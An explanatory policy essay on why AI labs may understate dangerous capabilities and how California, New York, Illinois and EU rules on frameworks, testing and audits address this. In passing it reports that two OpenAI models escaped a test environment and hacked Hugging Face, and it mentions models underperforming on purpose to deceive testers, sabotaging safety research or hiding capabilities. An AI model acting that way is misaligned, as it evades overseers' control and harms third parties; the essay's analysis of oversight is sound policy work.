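# Transparency laws and AI labs' incentive to understate dangerous capabilities

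## Why would a lab understate what its models can do, and how could a transparency law help?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. California and New York define them as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The few companies that build them, usually called labs, test new models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. The labs run most of these tests and interpret most of the results themselves. Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have tried to make that process more visible to outsiders.

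Labs usually plan their response to test results through if-then commitments, an idea Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer could release it only in a form that reliably withholds such advice from a determined user. The developer would also have to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft by terrorists.

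The level of ability that triggers the promise is called a capability threshold. A lab sets out its thresholds, tests and safeguards in a safety framework. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

Part of the appeal of tying safeguards to a capability threshold is that people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on what should happen if they do. A lab also pays for safeguards only once its model needs them. But this gives the lab a reason to hope that its model falls short of the threshold, and the lab runs the test itself.

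### Four ways to understate

A lab can decline to test a model for dangerous capabilities, or it can test with weak elicitation, which means putting little effort into drawing out the model's full ability. The Carnegie Endowment primer explains that a model that looks harmless in one test may show the capability after different prompting, extra training or access to better tools. A low score may therefore reflect either a limited model or a lack of effort by the tester, and an outsider who sees only the score can't easily tell which.

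A lab can also read an unclear result as below the threshold. Results are often unclear because nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would be to give novices a model and see whether they managed to build and release a weapon. Testers use safer substitutes, such as laboratory work with a harmless pathogen or, much more often, questions about biology and chemistry. These tasks are easier than the real one, so failing them is fairly good evidence that a model can't do the real one either. But if the model passes, somebody has to judge how much more it could do.

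Finally, a lab can conceal a clear result. This is the only one of the four that requires the lab to hide something it knows, since the people involved in the other three may believe everything they publish.

### What a test costs the lab

In a hypothetical example, a thorough test costs $5 million and has a 30% chance of showing that a model has crossed a threshold. That finding would cost the lab $200 million in safeguards and delay. The expected cost of testing is then 5 + 0.3 × 200 = $65 million, before counting any benefit from knowing the result. Safeguards and delay account for $60 million of that, so cheaper tests would barely change the lab's decision about whether to test.

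The benefits can be large, though. A lab that releases a dangerous model without safeguards may face lawsuits and lose customers. Its reputation suffers if others find what it missed. Staff who know about a skipped test can object, resign or talk to the press. Many people at these companies presumably don't want to help cause a catastrophe, even if avoiding one reduces profits.

To continue the invented case, suppose all this would cost the lab an average of L if it released a dangerous model without safeguards, and that safeguards would prevent that loss. Testing pays when 0.3 × L is more than $65 million, which means L must be above about $217 million. Now suppose that releasing the dangerous model without safeguards carries a one-in-ten chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm to society is $1 billion, easily enough to justify the test. But if the lab would bear only a fifth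 of that harm, L is $200 million and the lab does better by not testing.

### The economics of not looking

A law could address this by making labs disclose what they find. Economists have studied this remedy for other products since the 1980s. Its drawback is that a firm has less reason to look for bad news if it must publish it.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, give the clearest version. A firm does not know how much harm, h, its product causes, but can pay to find out. Buyers can't see whether it has done so. Write π(h) for the firm's profit when buyers know the harm. Under a duty to disclose, and with no liability for harm, the information is worth

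E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

to the firm. That is its average profit when buyers learn the true harm, minus its profit when they assume the average harm. Without the duty, the firm can publish good news and sit on bad news. Buyers grow somewhat suspicious of silence, but a silent firm may simply never have tested, so their suspicion has a limit. The option to stay quiet makes information more valuable, and more firms pay for it.

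In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that must disclose its test results still gains from testing, because good news raises demand. The duty to disclose therefore reduces testing but doesn't end it. An AI lab may gain less from good news than that firm does. If nothing stops the lab from releasing an untested AI system, a reassuring result mostly confirms a decision it could have made anyway.

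The older papers make a weaker case against disclosure duties than a quick summary suggests. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984; published in a journal in 1985) treats testing as free. According to Polinsky and Shavell (2006), an earlier version of the product-risk paper, the result is that firms test and disclose everything even when disclosure is voluntary. A duty to disclose can weaken the pressure to test, because a law-abiding firm's silence then suggests that it never tested.

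Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) assumes that testing is costly and concludes that requiring sellers to disclose information is socially desirable, because they test too much when disclosure is voluntary. This conclusion depends on sellers capturing the whole gain from a sale, and on buyers and sellers knowing equally little beforehand.

The assumption of equal ignorance fits an AI lab poorly, because the lab has watched its model through months of training. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) drop that assumption in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*. Their example is a homeowner who suspects that there is water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor. When bad news would call for repairs, a duty to disclose leads owners of the better houses to investigate so that they can set themselves apart, while owners of the worse houses don't investigate and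 hope to pass for average. This case seems closest to the lab's situation, which is worrying because the labs with the most reason to suspect a problem are the ones that stay ignorant.

Tougher enforcement does not automatically fix this. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) presents a model in which inspections and fines reduce selective reporting but also lead firms to test less, partly because the public trusts a silent firm more when it knows that inspectors are looking. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) finds something similar even when tests cost nothing. If the regulator sees every result, a firm with much lower safety standards than the regulator may stop testing early, because one more test could produce evidence that is weak but still enough to get the product withdrawn. When their standards are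 close, the regulator does better if it sees every result.

These are theoretical results, and nobody has measured the effect in AI labs. The best-known evidence of firms choosing ignorance comes from chemicals. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce, and partly blamed liability law. Victims had to prove that a product caused their illness, so a manufacturer could generally avoid liability by doing no research, and any research it did might give victims the evidence they needed.

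Her argument assumes latent harms, such as cancers that appear decades later and have many possible causes. She notes that it may not hold where harm is immediate or has a distinctive signature. A cyberattack does its harm quickly, but it could still be hard to show that a particular model made the difference, so I expect her argument to apply only in part.

Regulation can have the same effect. Wagner (2004) found that existing laws did not require firms to assess the harm they might cause, and penalised firms that did by regulating them further. An if-then commitment without a firm duty to test has much the same structure.

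The solution is to require labs to test for dangerous capabilities as well as disclose what they find. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a disclosure duty wouldn't discourage testing if the government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information, but their examples show why it can't. US rules require manufacturers to test mattresses against a flame for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and not for toxic smoke. Regulators can require a specific test more easily than they can make a firm investigate thoroughly, which is the same problem as with elicitation. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) argues for liability rules that make corporations rigorously investigate what they deliberately do not know.

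### Anthropic's experience with fixed thresholds

Some testimony comes from inside a lab. Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, tied capability thresholds to required safeguards and implied that the company would pause if it could not put them in place. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

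Karnofsky's account of the old thresholds is mixed. In May 2025, Anthropic had an unclear result and could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of weapons misuse was low, so it chose caution and adopted its "ASL-3" protections. Karnofsky credits the policy with pushing many teams to make the models harder to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help).

The next thresholds covered more serious help with weapons and the acceleration of AI research, and people generally understood them to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leadership thought models might well reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without a pause or something close to it. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

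Karnofsky was defending a policy change, which is a reason for some caution about his account. Still, he volunteered something unflattering about his own employer, and his account fits the arithmetic above, in which the temptation to understate capabilities grows with how demanding the safeguards are. The threshold prompted useful work when the safeguards were hard but achievable, but it distorted the risk assessment when they meant stopping.

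He also describes a "grey zone" in which a lab can show neither that risk is low nor that it is high. Nine months after the ASL-3 decision, and after a well-resourced randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A lab could spend a long time in that zone, where the outcome depends on how unclear results are interpreted.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy keeps the ASL-3 protections but turns many of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It adds a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. Karnofsky expects the reports to be more honest now that an alarming conclusion no longer triggers such heavy self-imposed consequences. He is probably right, but those consequences were also meant to protect the public.

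Williams and Freund were rather negative about Anthropic's policy change at first but came to see it more favourably. They agree that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, and they prefer candour to promises that the company would not keep. They also think that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They say the company is "grading its own homework" because independent review of the Risk Reports applies only in narrow conditions.

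### From SB 1047 to the EU Code

California's legislature first tried to attach legal consequences to danger itself. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required safety protocols and outside audits, and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

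Newsom turned to a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) outlined the approach that shaped SB 53. He signed the bill exactly a year after the veto. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that governments may lock in bad rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait. So the state trusts labs, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the power to check them. The main aim is to produce evidence for later policy. Some of the writers have close ties to the subject. For example, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 expert group, now works at Anthropic.

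New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with legislators. The 2026 amendment brought the act close to California's SB 53. It also removed the act's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so neither state now has the kind of prohibition that SB 1047 proposed.

The EU's AI Act, a binding law from 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign the code must show compliance by other means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

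| Instrument | Whom it covers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and of some costly modified versions | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with further duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same developers as SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
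| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories whose models have systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Voluntary; the AI Office has had powers to enforce the underlying Act since August 2026 |

Newsom's complaint about size applies to SB 53 too, because its coverage also starts from training computation. That measure is crude, but it prevents a lab from escaping the state laws by running a weak test, since coverage doesn't depend on the results. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, a provider above 10^25 operations may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and a low capability score would support that argument.

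## Do the laws make a lab look for dangerous capabilities, or only say how it looks?

The state laws cover a lab whatever its tests show, but the lab may not have to run good tests. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require large labs to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but let the labs decide most of what it contains. SB 1047 would have required an assessment of each model before release. The EU Code goes furthest, because it also sets a standard for how hard a lab must try to draw out a model's abilities.

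### SB 1047's duty to assess

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a model, to write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework, and to make senior staff responsible for seeing that everyone followed it. The protocol had to include a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had complied.

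The bill came close to requiring elicitation, though it did not use the word. The protocol had to describe in detail how the tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which included extra training, access to tools and the removal of safeguards. A developer that tested only the unmodified model would probably not have complied.

The later clauses of SB 1047, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), contain a duty that SB 53 lacks. Before releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to record the tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. It did not have to publish those records, but a senior officer had to sign a yearly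 statement to the Attorney General that included the outcome of the assessment.

SB 1047 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whether or not the developer had found the risk, so a weak test would not have made a dangerous release lawful. But a developer facing a ban has a strong reason to read unclear results favourably, and someone would have had to decide what "reasonable care" in testing meant.

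### SB 53 and its New York copy

SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them, how it applies safeguards in response, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The other subjects are industry standards, outside assessors, updates to the framework, security of unreleased weights, safety incidents, internal governance and risks from internal use.

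None of this sets a minimum test. A lab whose framework promised only to ask its model a set of written biology questions would seem to meet the duty by asking them. But the words "comply with" turn what used to be a voluntary promise into a legal obligation.

The lab must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to warn anyone beforehand.

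When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report must summarise the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments under its framework, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps taken to follow the framework. Developers with revenue of $500 million or less only have to give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the originals for five years.

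Using a model in-house does not require a transparency report. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. If the lab has made no assessment, it has nothing to summarise, although its framework must describe how it assesses these risks.

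*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as break-ins to computer systems. A month earlier, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and the head of another AI company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Whatever OpenAI's motives, the proposal addresses a real gap in the law, since much of the danger can arise before anyone writes a transparency report.

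New York copied almost all of this: the framework, the duty to comply with it, the 30-day rule, the transparency report and the internal-use summaries. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the two states' frameworks and reports as identical. The bill itself, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), differs slightly. New York frameworks must describe the ten subjects "in detail", and a new state office must agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries that isn't quarterly.

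That office can also write rules. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes this power as broad. This power could become the most important difference between the states. But the additional requirements the act mentions concern reporting and publication, so a New York rule on how to test a model might be open to challenge.

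### The threshold report that California dropped

SB 53 nearly included a stricter disclosure duty. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (July 2025) set out amendments that Senator Wiener had accepted. They would have required labs to list their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what they would do if a model reached one. In each transparency report, labs would have had to disclose whether the model had reached a threshold and explain why the evidence supported their conclusions. They would also have had to tell the Attorney General the first time any model reached a given threshold.

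The committee argued that outside experts could check the lab's account by testing models against the same thresholds. It quoted documents from earlier that year in which Google and OpenAI had volunteered that their models were getting close to them. OpenAI had written that some of its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

By September the bill was narrower. In a second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the changes to "opposition concerns" and listed simpler disclosure requirements among them. It described the remaining requirement as a duty to explain "whether and how" developers assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Labs would have had to publish assessments of internal use under the July version, but these became confidential summaries. The committee's list of changes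 does not mention the threshold report, but a comparison of the July and September texts shows that it was removed, along with the duty to explain the reasoning behind a release and the limitations of the tests.

The loss may be smaller than it looks for released models, because an honest summary of results would presumably mention a crossed threshold, and SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The loss is greater for models that a lab keeps in-house. Under the July version, the Attorney General would have learned of a first crossing whether or not the lab released the model.

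However, the July version would not have made labs look any harder for dangerous capabilities. The duty to report would have begun only when a lab concluded that its model had reached a threshold, which would have given the lab one more reason to avoid that conclusion. The September version also improved the July requirement that labs write, implement and publish a framework by adding the words "comply with".

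### The EU's standard for the test itself

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code requires signatories to evaluate their models for each systemic risk they identify. Four risks are always included: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The evaluations must be at least "state of the art" and include open-ended testing, in which testers look for abilities and behaviour that nobody predicted. Signatories also run lighter tests at trigger points during a model's life, such as after a certain amount of training.

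An appendix on elicitation requires signatories to minimise the risk that testers fail to draw out an ability, and the risk that the model deceives them by underperforming on purpose. The suggested methods include better prompts, tools, extra training and more computation while the model works on a task. At a minimum, testers must match the effort that the relevant misusers could manage, and test the model in a set-up that matches how people are likely to use it. If criminals could plausibly retrain a model and connect it to hacking software, a lab that tested it only through an ordinary chat window would break the Code.

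The Code is the only one of the four instruments that directly addresses weak elicitation, but its "state of the art" standard keeps changing, and the labs know more about it than the regulator does. Signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the Code does much less to constrain how a lab interprets an unclear result.

The AI Office does get material it can use to check a lab's evaluations. Signatories send it their full frameworks and, for each model, a detailed Model Report. In the report, the lab explains how it ran and scored the evaluations and how it elicited the model's abilities. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An expert reading those samples might notice, for example, that the model failed a hacking task because one of its tools was broken.

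The public sees much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and may leave out sensitive details. In California, by contrast, labs must publish on their websites most of what they have to disclose about their tests.

| Instrument | Must the lab test? | Standard for the test | What the public sees about testing | What the government receives about testing |
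|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, before release or wider use | Reasonable care, with replicable records | Redacted protocol | Full protocol on request; signed yearly statement |
| SB 53 | As its own framework promises | None | Framework; summary of results at release | Confidential summaries on internal use |
| RAISE Act, as amended | As its own framework promises | None | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus anything the new office requires |
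| EU Code | Yes, for each systemic risk | At least state of the art, including elicitation | Summaries, where necessary | Full framework and Model Report |

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous promise

A duty to follow your own framework is only about as useful as the framework. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%. A low score suggests that a lab has promised little that a state could enforce, but it doesn't prove that the lab tests badly, because SaferAI chose demanding criteria and scored documents rather than the testing itself.

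A dispute in February 2026 showed that even a fairly specific promise can be hard to enforce. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the dispute began when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. This meant OpenAI thought the model might facilitate significant cyber harm, especially if automated or used at scale.

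The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI then released the model without safeguards that its framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving, such as by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. If Midas was right, OpenAI broke SB 53 about a month after the law took effect.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model.

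OpenAI also maintained that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The company had no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Midas replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

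OpenAI didn't understate the model's hacking ability here. But even if it read the framework correctly, the need for safeguards depended on the model's autonomy, which was much harder to measure and which OpenAI judged for itself, though it may well have judged correctly. SB 1047's demand for objective, checkable requirements might have prevented the dispute about the framework's wording, but not the one about autonomy. The EU's elicitation rules would be more useful for the dispute about autonomy.

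OpenAI has also reported a more disruptive result. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it announced in August 2026 that an upcoming model, Astra, had hit a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI said that its tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is decent evidence that a lab will sometimes disclose a finding that disrupts its own work. However, the announcement came soon after the Hugging Face hack, when playing down its models' hacking abilities would have been difficult.

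In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex. In September it subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation that covered the Hugging Face hack, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued OpenAI in November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges deceptive safety claims. No court has yet decided what a lab must do to comply with an ambiguous framework.

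### Rewriting the promise

A lab that finds a commitment inconvenient can change it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how easily outsiders can follow such changes. Zhu gathered 43 versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with their changelogs and announcements, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences. For each material change, Zhu asked whether somebody who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn what had changed and in which direction.

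Companies had published an account for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published none. The eight pairs with accounts contained 392 material changes, and the accounts failed to fully identify 64% of them. That share falls to 30% under a more lenient measure, which counts a change as identified if the account names its general area without the details.

Some of the missed changes directly concern testing. When Anthropic moved to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it did not mention in its account that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The company replaced this with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened"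 its capability levels.

Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a less prominent or non-binding place. The share falls to just under half if 173 new commitments are also counted. Companies' accounts of the changes failed to fully identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

These numbers are rough. Claude models did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, their answers often differed from the study's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. Agreement on this point was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, although the overall rates moved by only a few points. The 64% also depends on how finely one divides a framework into commitments, and it falls to 49% when counted by section.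 None of this shows that companies hid changes on purpose.

SB 53 has not visibly helped so far. The rate was 60% for revisions before January 2026 and 67% for those after, but three pairs before and five after are too few to make the difference meaningful. A company can satisfy the law with a general justification for its new framework. The EU Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, but this can also be quite general. Signatories must send each update to the AI Office within five business days.

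Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of this information and take almost no effort to produce. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision.

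## Who checks a lab's own assessment?

Published frameworks and transparency reports show outsiders what a lab thinks of its own model. External assessment lets someone else check whether the lab is right. An evaluator who gains nothing from a low dangerous-capability score has no reason to stop after a weak test or to interpret an unclear result in the lab's favor.

The earlier example, in which crossing a threshold costs the lab $200 million, gives a sense of how good the check must be. Suppose the model really is dangerous and an outside evaluator would discover this with probability q. A lab that admits the danger pays $200 million. A lab that understates it pays nothing if the evaluator misses the problem. If the evaluator finds it, the lab pays the $200 million plus a further loss P (in millions), such as a fine or a damaged reputation. Honesty is cheaper when

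q × (200 + P) > 200, or P > 200 × (1 − q) / q.

If the evaluator has a 50% chance of catching the lab, P must be above $200 million to deter it. If the chance is 90%, about $22 million is enough. But if P is zero, the lab loses nothing by understating its model's capabilities, because if caught it only has to install the safeguards it should have installed anyway.

A lab with enough control over its evaluator can lower q by providing only a restricted version of the model or too little time to test it, and can lower P by blocking publication. An evaluator who hopes for another contract may also go easy on the lab without being asked.

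An evaluator tries to find out what a model can do, while an auditor checks the lab's records to see whether it did what its framework or the law required. A lab can therefore pass an audit even if the tests it faithfully carried out were weak. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have judged whether OpenAI had applied its own rules correctly, but only an evaluator could have measured the model's autonomy.

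### Audits in state law

SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in 2024, would have required annual audits from January 2026. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, assessed the developer's compliance and internal controls, and reported any violations. Because the bill also required careful testing, an auditor could hardly have judged compliance without examining the quality of the tests. Auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the rules would have faced civil penalties.

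SB 53 requires large developers only to disclose their use of outside evaluators, so a lab that used none can comply by reporting that. The California Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis describes an amendment, following the advice of Newsom's expert group, that would have required annual third-party assessments. Legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

New York dropped its audit requirement at about the same stage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March, required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The amended Senate text, 6953-B, has no such requirement, and the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) identifies that text as the one the legislature passed. The requirement was therefore removed before the bill reached Governor Hochul,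 not in her negotiations over it, although MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) mentions the missing audits in its account of the final deal.

Illinois will require large developers to have an annual audit from 2028 under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act covers these developers on much the same terms as SB 53 and copies most of its duties, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement as an obligation "with no analog in California or New York law". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that a developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

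The details below about the auditor's position come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which was written before final passage.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as introduced | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audits due | January 2026 | Once the act took effect | January 2028 |
| Duties the auditor checks | Include careful testing and the ban on unreasonably risky releases | Include safeguards and the ban on unreasonably risky releases | Following the lab's own framework, publishing reports, not misleading the public about catastrophic risk |
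| Auditor's independence | Left mostly to state regulations | "Independent", without further rules | No financial interest in each other; fee can't depend on the result |
| What the state may see | Full report on request | Full report on request | Redacted report |

An Illinois auditor will mostly check whether a lab kept promises that the lab wrote itself. But the audit covers every duty in the same section of the law, including the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could use that ban to examine whether the lab's published account of its test results was fair, or could more cautiously confirm only that the right documents exist and find "substantial" compliance.

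The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the lab published, but the lab can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Illinois exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain some. But the engrossed text gives state officials a right only to the redacted version, a weaker right than SB 1047 offered.

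### The EU's outside evaluators

The EU Code requires labs that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests (European Commission, *Safety & Security Chapter*, Appendix 3.5). The lab must give the evaluators adequate access, which may include the model's written reasoning, its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The lab can't store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission, which makes it harder for the lab to learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

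One of two exemptions lets a lab skip the outside evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have completed the Code's full risk assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The lab must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

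The new model counts as similarly safe only if it creates no materially different route to harm that the lab can reasonably foresee. It must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, although the lab may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

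This exemption is of little use for a new flagship model, because labs build flagships to outperform their predecessors, and deliberately scoring badly on general benchmarks would hurt their marketing. It is more useful for small updates and cheaper models. A lab might try to compare each update with the one before, so that many minor increases added up to a large one. The Code seems to prevent this, because a recent model that skipped part of the full assessment wouldn't qualify as a reference.

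The more serious problem is that the lab runs the benchmarks and decides whether the exemption applies. A lab whose tests are too weak could therefore avoid the outside evaluation that would have exposed the weakness. Under the Code, labs are supposed to allow a wide safety margin for measurement error, and the AI Office could challenge a lab's decision.

A lab can also proceed without outside evaluators if it fails to find qualified ones. It must start looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still can't appoint anyone, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

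This second exemption looks easier to abuse. The lab decides who is qualified, and if it offers poor terms on a tight schedule, it may get no suitable replies. The appendix doesn't require the lab to get the AI Office's permission to go ahead, and "take into account" has no fixed consequence. The largest labs would struggle to argue convincingly that they couldn't find anyone, since organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, already do this work. A smaller company that needed a specialist in biological weapons might have real difficulty finding one. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies ask the AI Office for help.

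Even when no exemption applies, Appendix 3.5 doesn't give evaluators a right to publish what they find.

### A regulator that can test for itself

The AI Office can examine a lab's models without the lab's invitation or money. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let it demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. If that information is insufficient, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

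The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

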